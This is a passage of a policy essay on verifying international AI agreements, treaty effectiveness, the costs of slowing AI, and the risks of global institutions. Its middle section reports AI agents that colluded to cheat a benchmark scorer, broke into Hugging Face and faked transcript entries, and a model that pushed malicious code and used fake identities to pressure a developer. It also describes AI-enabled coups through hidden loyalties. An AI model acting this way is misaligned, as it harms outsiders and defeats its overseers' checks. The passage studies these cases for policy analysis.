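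*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses thousands of chips at a time. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide separate evidence of a violation. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme only about 15 years after it began to expand. The hardware methods are not yet robust against a determined government.

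*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) gives no more reason for optimism about the hardware than earlier work. It assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work started now, the meters would not be common before 2032. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would be too early for the meters to help.

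An early treaty would therefore have to rely on people instead of technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that physical access can often substitute for methods that are not ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. To check what the chips were doing, they could rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results matched. But they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, and none exists. If none of this worked, the owner could switch the chips off. Inspectors could verify that much more easily, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

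None of this would catch a government that stole a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher and Thiergart say protecting models from theft is one of the jobs that must start early. Besides limiting compute, a treaty could also require safety tests before release. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested, and that the tests measured what they were supposed to. Checking the tests themselves is a scientific problem that would remain even if both governments were honest.

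### How much intrusion each method needs

Many sovereigntists object to inspection itself, whatever it finds, so it matters what each method would ask of a country:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What the state has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where the large sites are | In use | Nothing |
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Mostly available | Audits of its companies |
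| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | About a year | Regular signals from its chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Nearly ready | Staff talking to outsiders |
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips a site holds | Possible now | Foreigners inside its data centres |
| Meters inside chips | How much each chip computes | 2032 or later | Monitoring hardware in its machines |

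Satellite monitoring has the best precedent. The 1972 missile agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on each side's own means of observation, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. Neither had to admit inspectors. But satellites cannot detect what a data centre is computing. Checking that requires a state to let inspectors in or install monitoring equipment.

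Countries could check each other's compliance without a world body. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, much as Americans and Russians once watched each other's missile factories. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and says it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A sovereigntist like Rabkin, who accepts promises between states, could accept this more easily than an agency with its own powers.

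The harder objection is that inspectors may be spies. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a reply to Plan A, points out that even with verification, each side must trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other side's willingness not to use inspections to gather intelligence. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American agencies had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Companies would also worry about their secrets, and a stolen frontier model would be a far bigger loss than most of what inspectors could take from a missile factory.

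Timing a chip's replies is the least intrusive way to track individual chips. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten methods that the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rated both this method and on-site inspections highly effective, but only inspections invasive. Both methods might also serve a treaty, but while an exporter can make monitoring a condition of sale, nobody can impose that condition on chips that China makes for itself.

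Some American conservatives already want this kind of monitoring. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) supported the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. By July 2026 the Senate's annual defence bill looked likely to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out kill switches.

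China has the same suspicion, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. The American bill covers only exported chips. A treaty would have to apply the same checks to data centres in Texas and Virginia, and its American supporters have not offered that.

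## How large is the danger, and what would delay cost?

Admitting foreign inspectors to data centres makes little sense unless AI poses an unusual danger. People who deny this danger usually argue that nobody has shown how AI would cause a catastrophe, that earlier warnings came to nothing, that engineers can fix the faults that appear, and that the people who raise the alarm gain from it. All four arguments were easier to defend before July 2026, when AI agents in two separate tests attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to.

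### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the Hugging Face attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. They pieced together this sequence:

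1. In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. By accident, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board.
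3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They held back because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and notice. OpenAI had not built that check, so the cheat would probably have worked.
4. The agents turned to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. One found working credentials on the open internet, another managed to run its own code on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

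According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small trials the agents ran while working out how to disguise their actions. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the record, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

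OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove confidential details from their report. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that the other 5% of attackers ran on. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading. They did not study how training had produced the attackers' behaviour or whether the attackers would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which matter for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

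### A test that went wrong in Britain

On 28 July security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had been testing how well AI agents could hack, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Its technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 runs of two exercises. These cases came from 10 of the runs, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

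In the worst incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had set up the exercises incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution.

AISI could not tell at first whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent concluded in its written reasoning that the GitHub website it was using was probably genuine, but it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If so, the attack was more like a move in a game than a decision to hurt someone.

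In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which tested that explanation. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked as often as before, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So a mistaken belief that the target was fictional does not explain much. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be real or may come from recognizing the test. The replays used one scenario with an unusually permissive set-up, so they do not show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

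### The developers ask for a slowdown

On 28 July, the day AISI noticed its incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

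Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable group with the same faults might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

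Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, limits agreed on by companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei did not ask for a halt, and in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He did want a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

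Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the September call. Trump answered it with his "hoax" post. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke at the Security Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Bengio told the Council that the companies themselves admit the risk of catastrophe, and he called for licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

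Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the most prominent dissenter in the industry. He told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can lose control of an AI system that does not end the world, but in the earlier one Huang conceded much of what Amodei was asking for.

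### Four reasons for dismissing the danger

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* that Huang called the fears a distraction that was "not grounded on science". Andreessen similarly complained in 2023 that nobody had offered a testable hypothesis. The mechanism for misuse, however, is fairly clear. According to Axios, Amodei argued in January that most people who could use AI to make a biological weapon would not do so immediately, but that across millions of people and a few years there was a serious risk of an attack that killed millions.

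The mechanism for loss of control has more gaps. To kill on a large scale, agents would need the ability to do it, aims that led them to do it, a way to keep running when their owners tried to stop them, and a way past any human defences. The July agents were trying to get a good test score, and their attack faded when many of their runs ended on 12 July. But they adopted a goal that nobody had given them, recruited other agents to it, attacked a company and looked for ways to hide the evidence. OpenAI also says that agents got further into its own systems after 13 July. Sceptics can fairly say that the last steps are speculative, but the earlier ones no longer are.

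The complaint about failed predictions has some basis. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei himself thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently enough to teach anyone much about controlling them. Kahn (2026) judged in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei's forecasts had been largely right about what AI could do and less accurate about its effects on the world.

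But years without a disaster are only weak evidence against a small risk. Someone who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1% still expects 99% of years to pass without one, so ten such years would favour an estimate of zero by only about 1.1 to 1. They would be strong evidence against a prediction of disaster within ten years, which some people did make. Huang's forecast stops at 2030, so even if it is right, it does not show whether AI will be safe in 2035.

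The claim that the faults are fixable fits the 2026 evidence best. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks from a benchmark, and AISI can disconnect its test machines from the internet. Anthropic found four more incidents in tests of its own models, all in hacking exercises from one outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, although it had been told it had no access. Someone who saw only these cases might reasonably conclude that laboratories need better test equipment.

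However, correcting the equipment would not change what the agents do when they get stuck. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, often without knowing it. The Decoder noted that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes, and the same method may work for AI if the early failures are small enough to learn from. The attack failed, so AISI learned with little harm that models with safety training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people, which it said had not previously been clear.

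Huang also questioned the AI leaders' motives, in the remark quoted in the title of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. A slowdown would suit a company that was already ahead. But if Amodei was trying to protect Anthropic's position, his rivals should have been the first to object, and Altman and Musk endorsed him. All three might gain at the expense of newcomers, as Andreessen's theory of bootleggers predicts. That theory fits less well with Coxon, who gave up his job, and Bengio, who does not run an AI company. Huang's own motives are open to the same question, because he sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

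METR also has an interest, because it needs companies to keep giving it access. Its investigators admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, which would tend to make their account milder.

This evidence is not enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Nobody died in the two incidents, so they cannot show that mass death is likely, and Amodei's fear depends on an extrapolation that abilities will grow faster than developers can correct the faults. The incidents do make it hard to argue that the probability is exactly zero. Whether a small probability justifies slowing down depends on what people would lose by waiting.

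### Jones's model: growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asked how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society uses AI for T years and then stops. It keeps the income it has gained, and both the growth and the risk end. Expected welfare is

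exp(−δT) × u(c₀ exp(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving T years at a yearly risk of δ. The second is how well off people are if they survive, where c₀ is consumption today, g is the growth rate and u converts consumption into wellbeing. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. A further year of AI therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption and costs 1% of 6, or 6%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. When it reaches 10, society should stop.

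How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma), and commonly use values of about 1 to 3:

| γ | What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Years of AI use | Income grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
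| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Two people who agree about the danger and the growth could still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ, because 2% of 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%.

Jones then supposes that AI also saves lives, which makes people willing to accept a much higher risk of extinction. If 1% of people die each year and they discount the future at 1% a year, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. If AI halved the death rate, that would rise to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. They should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% for that gain, even if they cared nothing for extra income. Techno-optimists who say that slowing AI kills people therefore have a better argument than those who promise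 riches.

The 25%, however, is the risk people might accept if the alternative were never having the technology. Amodei proposes getting it somewhat later. Jones's simple model cannot be used to decide whether to wait, because its yearly risk stays the same no matter how long society waits.

### The price of one year

About 62 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.76%. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 62 million × f lives. If the delay cuts the chance of extinction by Δ, it saves 8.2 billion × Δ lives on average. The two are equal when

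Δ = 0.76% × f

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. The result is the same if the benefits arrive slowly. If AI prevented 1% of deaths in its first year, 2% in its second and so on up to 50%, a year's delay would mean preventing one percentage point fewer deaths in each of 50 years, which adds up to half of one year's deaths.

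Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should accept the delay if it removes a twenty-fifth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse even if the delay would remove all of it. A person who rejects every slowdown on these grounds therefore has to be confident that the danger is well below 1%, or that waiting would hardly reduce it. The second claim is easier to defend, because if only the most careful developers slowed down, the others would catch up and the risk might even rise.

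Some adjustments favour delay. Most people who die are old, so preventing a death might add 15 years of life on average, while extinction might take 45 years from the average living person. Counting years instead of lives would then cut the break-even figure to a third, though this adjustment would no longer apply if AI could stop ageing. Doctors could also keep using existing models during a slowdown, so f should include only the deaths that the delayed models would have prevented.

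Other considerations count against delay. Longer delays cause more deaths, and at f = 50% a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 3.8 percentage points to be justified. The first year of safety research probably also achieves more than the tenth. Disasters short of extinction justify much less delay. A one-year delay would lead to 31 million deaths, so it would not be justified even if it prevented an otherwise certain attack that would kill 10 million people. If only people alive today count, the case for waiting rests almost entirely on disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

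### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent everyone who would otherwise have lived later, while a year's delay would leave nearly all of them to be born. If N is the number of future people who count, the break-even figure becomes

Δ = (62 million × f) / (8.2 billion + N)

With births steady at about 130 million a year and f at 50%, the result depends almost entirely on how far ahead one looks:

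| Who counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.38 points |
| Also future people, discounted at 2% a year | 0.21 points |
| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years, without discounting | 0.022 points |
| Also everyone born in the next million years, without discounting | 0.000024 points |

Bostrom took this reasoning furthest in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that if humanity might settle other galaxies, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

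Many people think that someone who never exists has lost nothing, and on that view only the first row matters. Others accept that future people count but distrust any argument in which a tiny, unmeasurable change in probability outweighs millions of nearly certain deaths. Almost any delay looks justified under the last row's figure, even one based on a guess.

The larger figures for N also apply to outcomes other than extinction. If a delay became a permanent halt, every later generation would go without the cures too. Anyone who gives the distant future this much weight has to give the same weight to Caplan's fear of a permanent world tyranny.

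## Are global institutions dangerous, useless or neither?

Caplan fears that a world authority would become a permanent tyranny, while Kratsios says most international work on AI is symbolic. Many opponents of global governance make both complaints. The two are compatible only if they apply to different governments, since the same body can dominate Greece and be powerless against the United States. Most of the evidence fits that pattern. International bodies have sometimes coerced weak states with the support of strong ones, but they have rarely made a strong state do something it disliked.

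### How well treaties work

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first attempt to pool the statistical research on whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As Poirier described in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the team searched about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine. These covered 53 treaties.

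Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for any other subject. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reported how many of the treaties could punish a member for breaking them, for example through financial sanctions or expulsion:

| Subject | Treaties studied | With enforcement | Clear effect in the intended direction? |
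|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman find that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no measurable difference, which gives little support to the hope that reporting alone will restrain AI developers. But only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement, so the evidence that it helps is thin.

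The review also measured how clearly treaties worked rather than how much. To compare studies of child labour with studies of air pollution, the team converted every result to a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect / standard error

Z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers usually treat a Z above about 2 as significant. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 1% with a standard error of 0.2, and another cuts it by 20% with a standard error of 15. The first has a Z of 5 and counts as a clear success, while the second has a Z of 1.3 and does not. Some apparent failures may therefore be treaties that nobody has studied well enough.

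A deeper problem is that governments choose which treaties to join. A treaty can look effective because governments that already behave well sign it, having nothing to change, or harmful because repressive ones sign it for the diplomatic reward. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accepted that this bias was real but argued that a treaty can both attract the states most willing to comply and change what they do.

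The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including an association with more child labour. But nearly every country had ratified it by the late 1990s, so researchers have very few non-members for comparison. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, one study of the convention against torture found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that signing made torture more likely.

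The review found that treaties with fewer than about five members seemed to do better than those with hundreds, which gives some support to sceptics of a UN process on AI. Smaller treaties may do better because large negotiations weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies showed no measurable effect, while those negotiated through economic organisations did. But economic organisations mostly negotiate about trade, so the difference may be due more to the subject than to the forum.

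The review excluded bilateral treaties, so it cannot show whether a deal between the United States and China would work. As with a trade agreement, each side could respond to cheating by withdrawing its own concession. This is harder with a human rights treaty, because a country that breaks one mainly hurts its own people and other governments have little to withdraw.

### Ozone, pandemics and germ weapons

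The Montreal Protocol is the best case for global rules. *Lessons for COP30*, a 2025 article on the environmental site Earth.Org, reports that its members have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty banned trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, gave developing countries extra time to comply and set up a fund to pay their costs. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and that the largest could profit by selling substitutes.

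Members can also speed up the timetable for chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, though they have always reached consensus. Rabkin objects to this kind of power, but the Reagan administration signed the treaty and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. The power has not spread beyond its original subject, and private Chinese firms' secret production of CFC-11 shows that it is far from absolute.

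Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers and a supply chain that governments can restrict. But unlike a country that gave up those chemicals, a country that gives up a more powerful model cannot buy a harmless substitute.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had much less power over its members during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014) explained that the organization's rules let it recommend measures to states but not order them, although an emergency declaration carries weight. On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared an international emergency and advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but many governments imposed them anyway. The WHO also needed China's agreement to study how the pandemic began. Its team reached Wuhan in January 2021, and the WHO's director-general said afterwards that the team had struggled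 to get raw data.

Governments then negotiated a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's assembly adopted in May 2025. It cannot enter into force until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result. In May 2026 they agreed to keep negotiating, and PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, says the result will go to the 2027 assembly unless a special session meets first. The 2027 assembly will meet more than seven years after the first COVID-19 cases, and an AI treaty that took that long would regulate models that no longer mattered.

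The Biological Weapons Convention has even less institutional machinery. It has 189 member states, according to a background document from its Implementation Support Unit (2026). That unit has had only three or four staff posts for most of its existence, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs several hundred people. Since 2022 a working group has discussed how to strengthen the convention, and its draft final report (2025) would leave any decision to a later conference of all the members.

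The Soviet Union broke the convention on an enormous scale, but CBW Events (2026) points out that biological weapons never became widespread, as many people had feared they would. The convention may have helped by making the weapons shameful. But germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, so many governments might have avoided them without a treaty. AI that gives its owner an economic and military advantage will be much harder to give up.

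### Bodies that took more power than they were given

Some international bodies have taken powers that their members never formally granted. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes three cases and calls them "authority leaps" because they happened suddenly during a crisis.

Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 without public debate. It ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had ratified. Until then the Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, and several lawyers argued that it had no right to legislate for the whole world. Its permanent members said the UN Charter gave it that right.

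The United States drafted most of the resolution and had to change little at home. The worst effects were in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new rules against their domestic opponents. The Council has since passed similar laws on weapons of mass destruction and on foreign fighters.

When SARS, a new and deadly form of pneumonia, spread in 2003, the WHO's rules did not even let it publicise an outbreak without the affected government's consent. It nevertheless criticised China in public and advised travellers to avoid parts of China and Canada. The disease stopped spreading among people within months, and in 2005 member states wrote many of the powers the WHO had claimed into its rules. Even though it had successfully claimed more power, the WHO was still too weak in 2020 to make China hand over data.

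The third case is the "Troika" of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which set the conditions for emergency loans to indebted countries in the euro crisis. To receive a third loan in 2015, Greece had to let its lenders review, and potentially veto, its economic legislation. Greece had asked for the money, but its parliament had little choice. Germany and the other creditors wanted the conditions, so the Troika had powerful governments behind it.

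Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that an authority leap needs at least the tacit consent of the strongest states. International courts also depend on consent. The European Union's court relied on national courts going along with it. The court of a southern African bloc ruled in 2008 that Zimbabwe had illegally seized white farmers' land, and the member governments suspended the court two years later. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body after accusing it of making up rules.

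The powers can be hard to remove once they exist. For example, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto the repeal of a resolution it likes. Kreuder-Sonnen describes this as a ratchet, but he chose his three cases to show that it can happen, so they are not evidence of how often it does. He also notes that many other crises did not lead to a leap in powers.

*International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of a later book by the same author, describes two cases in which such powers were partly rolled back. After 2001 the Security Council kept a blacklist of terrorism suspects, who lost access to their money and had no court to appeal to. In 2008 the EU's top court struck down the European measures that enforced the blacklist, and the Council gradually gave suspects more protection. The WHO also lost some authority after a backlash against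 its handling of swine flu.

He argues that opponents win when the powers harm individuals, the sense of crisis has faded and the measures look unnecessary. In the case of AI, a system that watched private citizens would probably provoke resistance as the blacklist did. But limits on data centres could easily become permanent, because they would mostly affect governments and companies, and the fear of AI might grow instead of fading.

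### Why AI could break the pattern

International bodies still depend on states for nearly everything they use. The UN has no army of its own, and its peacekeepers are soldiers lent by member states. Governments can stop paying, as the United States did before it left the WHO in January 2026. Staff can also refuse orders or talk to reporters.

A global body that controlled the world's most capable AI could use it to earn money, gather intelligence, break into computers and do the work of thousands of officials. It might then need much less outside help, and might no longer need the tacit consent of strong states, on which every earlier leap in the power of global institutions depended. No institution has ever been in this position, so eighty years without a global tyranny are weak evidence about what such a body would do.

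This danger comes from institutions that own AI rather than those that inspect it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a UN authority would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities, with no country able to veto punishments. The Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own or manage them. Some proposals for AI resemble the Baruch Plan. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would have good reason to fear it, whereas an inspectorate with no powerful models of its own would still need national governments to act on its reports.

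Past failures may also be a poor guide. If AI systems can read millions of shipping records or check a data centre's work without revealing its secrets, inspectors will miss less than they did in Iraq. But strong states could still ignore what inspectors find.

### Power without a global body

Rejecting a global authority does not remove the danger of tyranny, because a president, a general or the head of a company could also use AI to take control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that a very small group might do this even in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could help:

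- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone in charge of building AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would pass ordinary tests and show itself only after the army or the government had come to rely on it.
- A few people could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy for themselves, and use them to gather power until nobody could stop them.

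Their argument starts from the fact that coups need cooperation. In August 1991 a hard-line coup in Moscow collapsed after troops failed to storm the parliament of the Russian republic. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers held back, and legislators got into their chamber and voted to end it within hours. Machines that obeyed a single leader would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse.

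This is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. A plotter would also have to trust that his AI would stay under his control, which the UN panel says nobody can guarantee. The slow route, in which an elected leader replaces independent officials with obedient software, needs the fewest new inventions, and the leader would not need robot soldiers for a long time.

The report's remedies are mostly domestic. It recommends that AI companies write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, have outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several groups. It also recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. None of these measures requires a world body, and a single global AI project would make the problem worse by putting every capability in one place, creating the kind of single point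 of failure that Verdon fears.

However, if the person planning the coup runs the government, the national regulator probably works for them. Foreign inspectors would be harder to dismiss, and foreign governments would have a strong motive to listen to them.

This affects whether an inspectorate is worth its risks. By Caplan's figures, it might add about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of lasting tyranny. But suppose there is also a 3% chance that some faction uses AI to take lasting control, and that inspections would cut that chance by a third. The inspectorate would then reduce the risk of tyranny by a net three quarters of a point, and would be worth having even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

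These numbers are only an illustration, and a sceptic could reasonably set the second effect at zero. Inspectors who count chips would not find a loyalty hidden in an AI model. They would need access to the model itself, which governments would be much less willing to give. A ruler with the strongest AI could also expel the inspectors.

### Safeguards and the sceptics' answers

The simplest safeguard is a narrow mandate, such as permission only to inspect training runs above a stated size. Sceptics can point to the Security Council and the WHO, both of which went beyond their mandates when they thought a crisis required it. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?* describes an "emergency trap", in which a body with emergency powers has a reason to treat more and more problems as emergencies. The WHO's record gives this only limited support, since the WHO had declared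 just three international emergencies by August 2014.

An institution is more likely to stay within its mandate if it lacks the means to exceed it. The WHO could stretch its right to give advice, but it had no police to close an airport. An AI inspectorate should likewise have no frontier models, and national authorities should carry out any penalty. The drawback is that a powerful government could refuse to cooperate.

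An expiry date ends a body's powers unless its members renew them. This gives the advantage to those who want to end a power rather than those who want to keep it, which matters a great deal if one veto can block repeal. The Security Council has had a similar rule for its blacklist since 2011. When an independent reviewer recommends removing a name, the name comes off unless every member of the committee objects or the full Council takes up the case.

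Sceptics answer that governments tend to renew treaties that are due to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members freely chose to extend it indefinitely. Most of them were probably right to do so. But letting a treaty expire can also remove a useful limit. The last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

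Withdrawal rights work for powerful countries. The American exit from the Paris climate agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes, a year after the United States gave notice. A poor country that depends on other members for loans or technology is less free to leave. And if a global body owned the only advanced AI, a country that left would lose access to it and still be subject to the body's power. A right to leave protects members only if they keep their own chips, engineers and models.

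Split control means that no single person or institution can act alone. Buterin's scheme, in which large AI machines would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, is the strictest version. Suppose each of three holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders could misuse the system | Chance that corrupt holders could block it |
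|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three signatures almost rules out misuse but makes it easy for one holder to block the world's AI until its demands are met. Requiring two is a better balance, unless one of these failures is much worse than the other.

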